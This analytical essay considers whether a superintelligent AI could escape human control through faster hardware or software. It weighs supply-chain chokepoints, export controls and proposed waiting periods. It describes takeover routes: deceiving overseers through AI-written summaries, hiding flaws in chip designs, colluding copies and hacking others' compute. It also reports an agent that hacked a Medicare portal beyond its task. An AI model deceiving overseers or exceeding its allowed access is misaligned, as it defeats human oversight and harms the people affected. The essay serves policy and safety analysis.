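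Forethought estimates that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Progress would then keep accelerating only if r were above 1. Forethought puts r for software between 0.4 and 3.6, so progress could instead slow down after the initial jump. That range already accounts for the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which is one of the main reasons to expect low returns.

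Even the initial burst of software progress could bring larger gains than new chips. Common estimates suggest that better software has made AI training roughly three times as efficient each year. At eight times that pace, one year would bring eight years of progress and make training about 6,600 times as efficient. Conventional chips have room to improve by a factor of about 245 in total, and an AI could achieve only part of that in the first year.

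Forethought thinks software could improve by about twelve orders of magnitude. It starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, while training a leading model of the near future might take 10²⁹. If each operation were equally useful, software would have to improve by five orders of magnitude to learn as efficiently as a person. Forethought adds four to ten more because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution didn't produce the best possible brain. It calls this a rough research note, and the comparison between brain and computer operations could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But even if the estimate were three orders of magnitude too high, software would still have far more room to improve than conventional chips.

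Cannell disagrees in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, arguing that programmers have usually taken only a few years to find most of what each generation of hardware could do, and that no engineer could make Unreal Engine 5, a modern game engine, run on a graphics card from 2000. Evolution and human researchers also independently arrived at similar neural networks, which Cannell takes as a sign that nothing dramatically better remains to be found. The game engine example is good evidence that fixed hardware has limits, but weaker evidence of how close AI is to them, because those programmers already understood how to draw a scene, while nobody fully understands how to train a mind.

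Some gains were still easy to get in 2026. AI quickly made models run faster on the same Jalapeño chips, as described earlier. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI had no code of its own for the unusual way DeepSeek's models handle attention, the step that relates each word to the others. Codex wrote it without help from engineers who specialise in such code. OpenAI had also not yet used speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few words and the large one checks them together. Shan and colleagues say this typically makes each word three to five times cheaper to produce.

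These are gains in running an existing model, and they came quickly partly because the chip was new. They are also limited, because no code can run faster than the chip's peak rate. The thousandfold gains in Forethought's estimates would have to come from better ways of training and designing models, and speeding up code on one chip is only weak evidence for gains of that kind.

The software route also has a physical delay. If a new training method requires a new training run, an AI has to wait about three months to benefit from it, roughly as long as for a rushed batch of chips. But it could immediately apply the result to every chip the laboratory owned, whereas the batch would fill less than one group of racks. Some improvements, such as faster code or better use of an existing model, don't require retraining.

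This supports Yudkowsky's view that an AI would turn to software before new chips. If he is right, a company that watched only its chip orders could miss the fastest part of the process. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research. Epoch is more doubtful that large numbers of such AIs could then produce radical physical technologies within a couple of years, because a shortage of brilliant workers may not be the main obstacle.

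## Whether better hardware would give an advantage people could not resist

Chips only do arithmetic, so an AI with better chips would gain power only if the extra arithmetic produced better research and plans, and if those led to money, control of other people's computers or military force. Each of these steps needs something that chips can't supply.

### From faster arithmetic to power

More computing power lets an AI run more copies of itself, but making each copy think faster is harder. A language model mostly writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before, so speed requires a chip that finishes each step quickly, as Jalapeño does. Shan and colleagues report that a model running on it wrote over 700 tokens (about 500 words) a second for a single user. At that rate, the model writes in ten seconds what a person would take about 20 minutes to read.

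Faster copies are probably worth more than extra ones. In his published debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argues that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred would do in a hundred years. He adds that four chimpanzees don't equal one human, even though a chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the size of a human's.

Growth in the number of copies also comes more from software than from chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of AIs the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year. Extra hardware multiplies it by 2.5 and more efficient software by 10, so hardware accounts for about 1.3 of the 4.6 doublings each year.

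To do research, the AI also needs experiments. The same paper predicts that AI labour will speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. To plan, the AI needs to know what people and organisations are doing, which it can't work out by thought alone.

Computing makes money only if customers pay for it. OpenAI has too little electricity for its data centres, so a machine that does five times as much work per megawatt could let it serve five times as many users from the same building. Prices would fall if rivals bought similar machines. The income would also belong to a company with human officers, and the AI would have to persuade or deceive them before it could spend any of it.

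Hacking could give an AI more computing power than new chips would, though it requires targets with flaws and a way to reach them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If an AI with OpenAI's share seized a third of the rest, it would have roughly three to four times as much as before, without manufacturing anything. The owners would probably notice that their chips had stopped doing their work, though perhaps not immediately if the AI used the chips only when they were idle.

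Skill at hacking doesn't automatically cause widespread damage. Polls in June and September 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. This is only mildly reassuring, because a superintelligence that needed computing power would attack data centres rather than households.

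Military strength is the advantage that depends most on things other than chips. An AI could plan a campaign or disable an enemy's networks, but somebody would still have to build the weapons, supply the fuel and hold the territory.

### What new machines add to a fleet

A laboratory rarely replaces all its machines at once. Suppose new machines do g times as much work per megawatt as the old ones and run on a fraction p of the fleet's power. If the total power stays the same, the fleet's output is multiplied by

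1 + p(g − 1)

Shan and colleagues put g at 5.4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems compared with its GB200 systems. If 10 per cent of the power goes to the new machines, total output rises by 44 per cent. The table also shows the result for the 32-fold improvement considered earlier.

| New machines' share of power | Total output if they are 5.4 times as efficient | Total output if they are 32 times as efficient |
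|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04× | 1.3× |
| 10% | 1.44× | 4.1× |
| 25% | 2.1× | 8.8× |
| 50% | 3.2× | 16.5× |
| 100% | 5.4× | 32× |

The figure of 5.4 somewhat overstates what a laboratory would gain by upgrading today. It compares early Rubin results with GB200 results from 2025, so that the software for each system is about equally new, but GB200 machines have since had another year of software improvements.

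A 44 per cent gain is also small compared with ordinary growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it grows by 44 per cent in about three months. Replacing the whole fleet with machines 5.4 times as efficient would equal about 15 months of growth.

A laboratory's rivals are also adding computing power. World AI computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, and the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold, because newer systems run agents better than their raw arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI also finds that the amount of computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If a laboratory upgraded a tenth of its fleet and then added nothing more, the rest of the industry's growth would erase its relative gain within about five months.

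If only OpenAI got the better machines and everyone else's computing stayed the same, a 44 per cent gain would raise OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing from 10–15 per cent to 14–20 per cent. Replacing all its existing machines would raise its share to between 38 and 49 per cent. That would be an extraordinary share for one company, but others would still have more than half.

A single hot lot would barely change these figures. Its chips would draw about a thousandth of the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI's data centres had at the end of 2025, so even a 32-fold improvement would add about 3 per cent to the fleet's output.

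These averages don't show the advantage an AI could gain by reserving the new machines for its own research and planning and leaving customers on the old ones. In the 10 per cent example, the new machines do 38 per cent of all the work. If the new chips also ran each copy faster, even a small batch might let a few copies think much faster than everyone watching them. Those copies would be hard to outwit, but they would still need other people's factories, money or computers to do much.

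### How large a lead would have to be

The usual term for a winning lead, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group's guide to one chapter, gives his definition as technology and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This is a very high standard. An AI that wrecked several countries' power grids before people destroyed it would have done terrible harm without meeting it.

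Bostrom argues that a project could gain one if it got far enough ahead of the next. In historical races to develop a technology, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. The value of such a lead depends on how fast the technology is improving. If two projects follow the same path L months apart, and their capability doubles every D months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

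If capability doubles every six months, a six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival. The same lead makes it 64 times as capable if capability doubles every month, and about 67 million times as capable if it doubles every week. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for a very fast takeoff. New chips arrive too slowly to cause such a takeoff on their own, unless a single generation brings an enormous gain. A 32-fold gain would put its owner 32 times ahead until a rival matched it.

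Yudkowsky and Soares think much smaller leads could be enough. They point out on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that groups of people have repeatedly dominated others through modest advantages in science, technology and planning, even though their brains were essentially the same. An AI could also copy itself and share what each copy learned with the others, and small advantages can compound quickly.

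Commenters on KatjaGrace's post debated the example of the Spanish conquistadors. One argued that the Spanish success was not a fluke, because a few hundred men had conquered an empire on two separate occasions. Others replied that the Spanish took hostages, brought diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and had far more local allies than soldiers of their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered that an AI could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

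Better weapons helped the Spanish conquerors, but they also needed people who expected to gain by joining them. An AI that followed their example would depend on its skill at persuasion, which might not improve much with another generation of hardware. This makes the example more relevant to AI but less relevant to chips. Famous conquests are also a biased sample, since historians have less reason to write about small advantages that didn't lead to conquest.

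The atomic bomb is a closer parallel, because it was a sudden advance in hardware that only one country had. A commenter suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities before anyone else had the bomb. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group within it would have found it hard to take control that way.

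Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be more willing than people to use such an advantage. Most governments would refuse a gamble with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed. An AI without their aversion to risk might accept it, so people's past restraint is weak evidence about what an AI would do.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated in a section of KatjaGrace's post that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Budgets have grown since 2014. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. A team with that budget would need a 200-fold jump to reach the same scale. Conventional chips could improve about 245-fold in total, but that would take many generations, and chips are only one part of what makes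 a company productive.

A commenter objected that an AI wouldn't have to outproduce the world, because it could instead aim to control the main armies or steal wealth faster than other people created it. Christiano replied that it would then have to be better at theft than everyone else, and that a state was more likely to confiscate a rich AI company's assets than to lose its own. But he allowed that if the world suddenly discovered that AI research was worth far more than anyone had thought, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent.

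### Hanson's argument that leads leak away

Christiano's doubts resemble an older argument in Robin Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (1999). Hanson says that predictions of a small group suddenly outgrowing the world assume a technology that is both very powerful and autonomous, meaning that progress in it depends on nothing outside it. He says no such technology has yet existed, and gives chips as one example of a technology whose progress depends on the rest of the economy. Making chips smaller keeps getting harder, and the industry keeps up because a richer world can spend more on the problem. A group that kept its chips to itself would give up the customers whose money pays for the next generation.

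In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. A lead tends to shrink when information leaks, when rivals share technical standards or own parts of each other, and when the winner has to buy from suppliers who profit from its success. It tends to grow when past wins make the next one easier, when a few choices decide a product's quality, or when laws stop competitors from sharing.

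The chip industry has several of the conditions that shrink leads. Broadcom, which developed Jalapeño with OpenAI, also shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. TSMC makes both Jalapeño and a competing chip, Rubin, on the same process. These suppliers can help one customer without revealing another's secrets, because the experience and money they gain from each order improve what they can offer everyone.

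AI models spread quickly as well. In October 2026 the best model that anyone could download, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Potential victims of an AI attack could therefore defend themselves with models only slightly behind the best. But the comparison can't include models that laboratories keep secret, and a superintelligence that hid its abilities might be much further ahead.

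Hanson also doubts that one project could find enough big ideas. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, but he calls even that "nowhere near enough". New chip designs would be unlikely to meet his standard, since conventional chips have only about eight doublings left.

Hanson's argument allows for fast growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, which disputes his views, quotes him as saying that if past trends continue, the world economy will go through a roughly ten-year transition sometime in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months. He and Yudkowsky disagree about who would own the new economy. In 2011 they debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs (Hanson 2011, *Hanson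 Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*).

Recent figures on who uses AI chips support Hanson for now, but that support may weaken. Epoch AI thinks that the five best-resourced AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. In an illustration from Epoch, two companies start with a fifth of the world's total and quadruple their computing power each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. Growth at that pace would soon become extremely expensive.

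Yudkowsky's strongest reply to Hanson was that even if trade and leaks stopped any one AI from getting far ahead of the others, AIs as a group could still get far ahead of humans. If they didn't care about people, they would gain by agreeing to take everything. Hanson answered that the AIs would rely on laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would find it hard to exterminate humans without weakening those institutions.

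That may hold while AIs need the same courts and contracts as people do. It is less convincing if AIs can build separate institutions that exclude humans, as groups of people have often excluded one another. Diffusion therefore makes a single AI less likely to take over through better chips, but it protects much less against many AIs that share an interest in taking over.

### More people who could say no

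The small group at a laboratory might not get the chance to resist. KatjaGrace distinguishes the people who work on a project from those who control it, and only a few of those in control need to be misled. They may learn about a new chip mainly from summaries that the AI wrote. If the AI produced 500 words a second, people could not read fast enough to check those summaries against the full record.

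Even well-informed people decide slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A company's directors would face a similar problem if they met once a month while the AI completed a chip design every week.

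But as long as an AI needs chips, people outside the laboratory have to cooperate too. For Jalapeño, they include staff at Broadcom, TSMC, Celestica and a memory supplier, which Shan and colleagues believe is Samsung. Laboratories also rent most of their computing from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, whose staff physically control the machines. Data centre owners depend on power companies or on suppliers of gas turbines.

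Involving more people makes resistance more likely only if some of them have a reason to object. If an order passes through 20 organisations, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing a problem and refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 64 per cent. If the order looks so ordinary that each has only a 0.1 per cent chance of refusing, that chance falls to 2 per cent. These probabilities are invented, and real suppliers wouldn't judge independently, since they all see similar paperwork. A refusal also achieves little if the customer can easily go elsewhere, so one from TSMC would matter far more than one from a maker of server racks.

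An AI wouldn't need to disguise its hardware orders, because companies already want faster chips and use AI to design them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warns that demand for AI agents may soon exceed the computing available to run them, which would raise prices for the best models. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 per cent. If an AI offered a chip with twice the output per megawatt, customers would be eager to pay for the masks, factories and power stations.

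A superintelligence's hardware would most plausibly get built because people wanted the advantage it gave them. Nobody would have to be forced or break a rule. Engineers would get a better product, suppliers would get paid and directors would see revenue rise. Even people who worried about the long-term result might go along with it, because a competitor would probably build the chip if they didn't.

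However, commerce usually gives the chips to other people, which is a disadvantage for the AI. Christiano notes that small groups tend to sell or lease a new technology because it is worth more when many people use it. Selling a better chip design would strengthen every buyer, including the AI's rivals. Similarly, KatjaGrace argues that copies of one AI might together achieve more than all of humanity and still lack a decisive advantage, because different owners would direct them towards different goals.

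The outcome would depend on whether those owners were really in charge. If the copies secretly worked together, every sale would give them more hardware. An AI could also hide a flaw in its chip designs that would let it take control later, and customers would have to find it even though the AI was cleverer than their engineers. If neither happened, the owners could turn the machines off, at least until their businesses depended on them.

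### When people hold the hardware

The people who control a superintelligence could use it to seize power, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats as a separate danger from a takeover by the AI itself. A company's directors, for example, could use an obedient AI to get better chips and then keep the results for themselves. They would already control the company's bank accounts and have the authority to sign contracts. The small group would offer no protection, because the people who could stop the project would be the ones who stood to gain from it.

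How much such a faction relied on other people would depend on how its AI improved. If better software were enough, it would need few outsiders, and Forethought thinks one company could pull far ahead. If it also needed new chips, companies in the chip supply chain would gain indirect power over it. If it needed more factories, power would spread further, to mining, construction and energy companies. Countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would then matter more. Forethought suggests that authoritarian governments might generally be better at this, so spreading power across more countries wouldn't necessarily be safer.

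A supplier's power is also limited because it usually can't take back chips it has already delivered. How much a refusal to deliver more would hurt the faction depends on how far it could get with the chips it had. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down, and further progress has to wait for hardware. Suppliers could then demand a say in how the faction used its AI. In another, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more and helps to invent much faster ways of making chips, so the faction might no longer need its suppliers by the time they thought of refusing.

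## How companies and governments could respond

Suppliers and governments can use their power over hardware only if they act before the chips arrive. They have to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do about it, and do it. If those steps take n, d and a months, and the AI needs h months to get new hardware running, they will be in time only if

n + d + a < h

The earlier estimates of h are two to four months for a rushed new design, about 13 months for one made at the normal pace, and about two years for a new fab. Recent events suggest roughly how long the other steps take.

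### How long institutions take

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another government body, then hacked the Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June.

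OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, after a weekend. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email, which was 92 days after the incident. For the first 83 of those days, OpenAI had told nobody in the Australian government. OpenAI has since apologised, and admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have responded better.

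The first 54 days are the most relevant to the small group, because in that time OpenAI's staff had records of what the agent had done but didn't find the breach in them. A chip order is harder to overlook, because somebody has to sign a contract and pay for it. But people can see an order without realising it is dangerous, and a superintelligence would probably hide its intentions better than this agent did.

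Governments can take much longer to decide. The United States began its current controls on advanced chip exports to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. BIS did not narrow this gap until 19 November 2026, 49 months after the chip controls began. Once the government had decided, it acted quickly, and the rule took effect three days after BIS filed it.

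| Step | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | OpenAI finds its agent's breach | 54 days |
| Warning the victim | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 days |
| Telling political leaders | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 9 days |
| Deciding | The US extends chip controls to rented computing | 49 months |
| Acting | The new rule takes effect after filing | 3 days |
| Acting on existing services | Data centres have to get licences | 90 days |

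In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. The 49 months may exaggerate how slow governments are, since a government that saw an emergency would not take four years to respond. But officials would first have to agree that there was an emergency, and an AI that ordered chips through ordinary channels would give them little reason to think so.

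### Where people can slow hardware

*Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that governments could slow progress in computing. Gwern was interested in delaying brain emulation, which would need enormous computing power. That power depends on ever more advanced chip factories, and fewer companies can afford each new generation. Twenty manufacturers could make 130-nanometre chips, but only five could make chips at 22 or 20 nanometres. A government, or several acting together, could therefore slow progress worldwide by regulating a few factories.

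Gwern argues that companies would slow chip progress themselves if they tried to escape regulation by building many small fabs, which are harder to regulate. Manufacturers improve their products and lower their costs as they make more of them, so small fabs would produce worse chips at higher prices. Gwern thinks states could slow chip progress but small groups such as terrorists could not.

Most of the essay's figures are more than ten years old, but the industry has become more concentrated since. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now make the most advanced processors in volume, though Rapidus hopes to join them, and all of them need ASML's EUV machines. Fab costs have risen more slowly than Gwern thought they might. He suggested that a leading fab might cost $100 billion at some point in the 2020s or 2030s, while the Samsung engineer puts today's cost at $10 billion to $25 billion.

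Gwern also pointed out that nobody had seriously tried to slow Moore's law in its first 60 years, so its steady progress didn't prove that it would continue if someone did. The United States has now tried to slow it in China, where SMIC has still made 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines. This suggests that a determined state can keep improving its chips, but more slowly and at a higher cost.

Fabs are only one place where people could intervene.

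| Point of control | Who could refuse | When a refusal would take effect | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Suppliers such as Synopsys | Within days | Free tools, or tools the AI writes itself |
| Foundries | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | At once, even for half-finished wafers | Few, for the newest chips |
| EUV machines | ASML, the Dutch government | After a year or more | Existing machines, older lithography |
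| Advanced memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | When stocks run out | Older, slower memory |
| Data centres and power | Cloud and power companies | At once | Moving the work elsewhere |

Governments have already restricted sales of some tools used to design and make advanced chips. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restrictions about six weeks later as part of a trade deal. Such restrictions would hurt a human design team more than a superintelligence, which could do without commercial tools. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China. This limits how many advanced chips China can make over many years, but a similar ban would not stop TSMC from filling an order with machines it already has.

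Foundries are the best place to stop a new chip, because a wafer is useless until it has been through every production step. The AI's owner may also have paid for the order months before delivery, which would give TSMC months to reconsider. But only data centres and power companies can stop chips that are already running. A government that wanted to stop an AI from improving its own software would have to act through them, and it would need to know which of the thousands of jobs in a data centre to stop.

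### What chip controls have achieved

Companies have usually adapted to chip controls faster than officials could revise them. The US rules of October 2022 restricted chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with connections slow enough to stay within the limits. The United States didn't issue rules covering the A800 until October 2023.

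US export policy has also changed direction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allies. The November 2026 rule formally cancelled most of it, including the control on weights.

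The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) says the aim is to bring the rules on remote access closer to those on shipping the chips themselves. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. By the speed given earlier, the second version of Jalapeño would score

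13,400 × 4 = 53,600

About 224 of these chips, less than two full racks, would therefore reach the limit. BIS tried to anticipate some ways of avoiding it. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an owner can't get round the limit by splitting the chips between buildings. The rule also applies if the owner starts serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That forecast comes from unnamed sources, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has reason to stress the damage. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese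 models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Chips are only part of the reason, because American AI companies are also cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. According to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, the two measures together threaten methods Chinese companies have long relied on.

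Controls on hardware can slow a well-funded competitor by months if officials keep closing gaps. They would do much less to restrain an AI inside an American laboratory, because they depend on where a company is based, not on what its AI is doing. If a scheming AI designed a new chip for OpenAI, the chip would look like a product of an approved American company.

But the controls have created some of the procedures that a government would need. American rules require foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless its designer has official approval or the foundry can show otherwise. The November rule makes that presumption harder to overcome. A foundry that already checks who designed a chip could also ask how much of the work an AI did, and whether any engineer can explain the result. Data-centre companies that track each customer's computing use could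 report sudden changes. Adding questions to existing checks would be much quicker than setting up a new agency after an emergency had started.

### Proposals to slow development

Several proposals would slow AI on purpose, most of them by targeting software or the use of existing chips. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request, quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories ask for the means to slow down, such as ways to check that everyone is keeping to an agreement, but don't say when to use them.

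In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower improvements in AI models so that safety work can keep up, though he expects progress to "still seem fast". At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider measures to pace development. The law would let the government block a dangerous model's release, or its training and use within the company.

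The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, so the small group would include more people who didn't answer to the company's managers. They might have found the Medicare breach sooner than OpenAI did. If their job covered hardware as well as models, they could also ask why a laboratory had suddenly changed a chip order.

The speed limit would be a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trained a much more capable model, it could not use that model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait longer. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests how a similar rule could work:

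1. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights, which identifies that version.
2. For a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, staff may use that version only for safety tests.
3. The developer may keep training the model in the meantime.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

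annawang argues for letting training continue because a ban would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. Better algorithms would also accumulate during a ban and could produce a larger jump when training resumed. A bigger weakness than continued training is that the hash only identifies a model, so the auditor would also have to see what is running on the company's computers to know that nobody is using the model for research.

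A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay software much as manufacturing delays chips. It would lengthen the three-month software loop to five or six months, about as long as TSMC normally takes to make a chip.

But the wait would delay progress less than those figures suggest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that the company could continue its research with its previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Using a simulation of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, they estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because several new models would each have to wait.

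Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gets similar results. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would mean a delay of about two months for AI that can fully automate AI research, and three and a half to five months for AI that can do nearly all office work. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. They don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's figures, since both calculations use the same group's work.

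Anthropic has started to slow down a little. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that the six-week delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research went on as usual, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both could be right, since a delay can put a company at a disadvantage in a race without much changing when the race ends.

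It isn't clear whether any of this would cover chips. Amodei's speed limit applies to using a model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". A faster chip does that indirectly, but a company could argue that chip design is ordinary engineering. If that argument were accepted, an AI that had to wait 90 days before working on its successor might spend the time on hardware.

Deterrence relies on rival states to stop a dangerous project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it was about to give the rival lasting dominance. The state would start with hacking and, if that failed, might attack data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from seeking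 sole control of superintelligence.

Deterrence works best when progress is slow and visible. Satellites can see a new fab or a large data centre years before it is finished, so rivals have time to spy, threaten and negotiate. Software improvements on existing chips can't be seen from outside, so a state might attack too late, or attack a harmless project by mistake and start a war. Deterrence also relies on governments fearing the loss of what they have, but an AI that secretly controlled a project might not care about its host country's losses.

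### Objections to slowing down

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, for example by costing newcomers more than they can afford. Anthropic could pay for risk assessments, licensed testers and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up could. It had also gone public less than two weeks before Amodei published the plan, so it had shareholders' interests to consider.

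But some parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic more than its smaller rivals, because a company with the best model loses most if it can't use that model for research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also wants individual states to be free to pass stricter laws, and says that a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Even if Anthropic does stand to gain, a waiting period could give people more time.

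The fear of losing to China is harder to answer, and Amodei shares it. He opposes a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways. He supports three chip-control bills: MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security. He also wants the two countries to cooperate on safety, and welcomes a new hotline between them for reporting AI incidents.

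Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers learn from American companies by distilling their models or stealing their secrets, so they would have less to copy. This argument is strongest while China is behind and weakens if Chinese companies start to rely on their own ideas.

The United States can slow down only as much as its lead allows. If China is six to nine months behind, a waiting period that delayed American progress by four or five months would use up much of the lead but not all. Slowing down for several years would lose it. Lifland thinks that learning how to make superintelligence safe will take many years, so he doesn't think a slowdown by the United States alone would be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international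 slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei's plan might work without China if a few more months are enough to solve the problem, but no American law can provide enough time if solving it takes ten years.

### Pressure to go faster

Much more money is going into speeding hardware up than into slowing it down. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

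Commitments on this scale make stopping expensive. Suppose a company has spent $100 billion on data centres that will last five years, and pays 5 per cent interest. If the data centres stand idle, it loses about $68 million a day. The lifetime and interest rate are illustrative, but such losses help explain why companies might accept a waiting period more readily than a pause, since the data centres can still serve customers and run older models during a waiting period.

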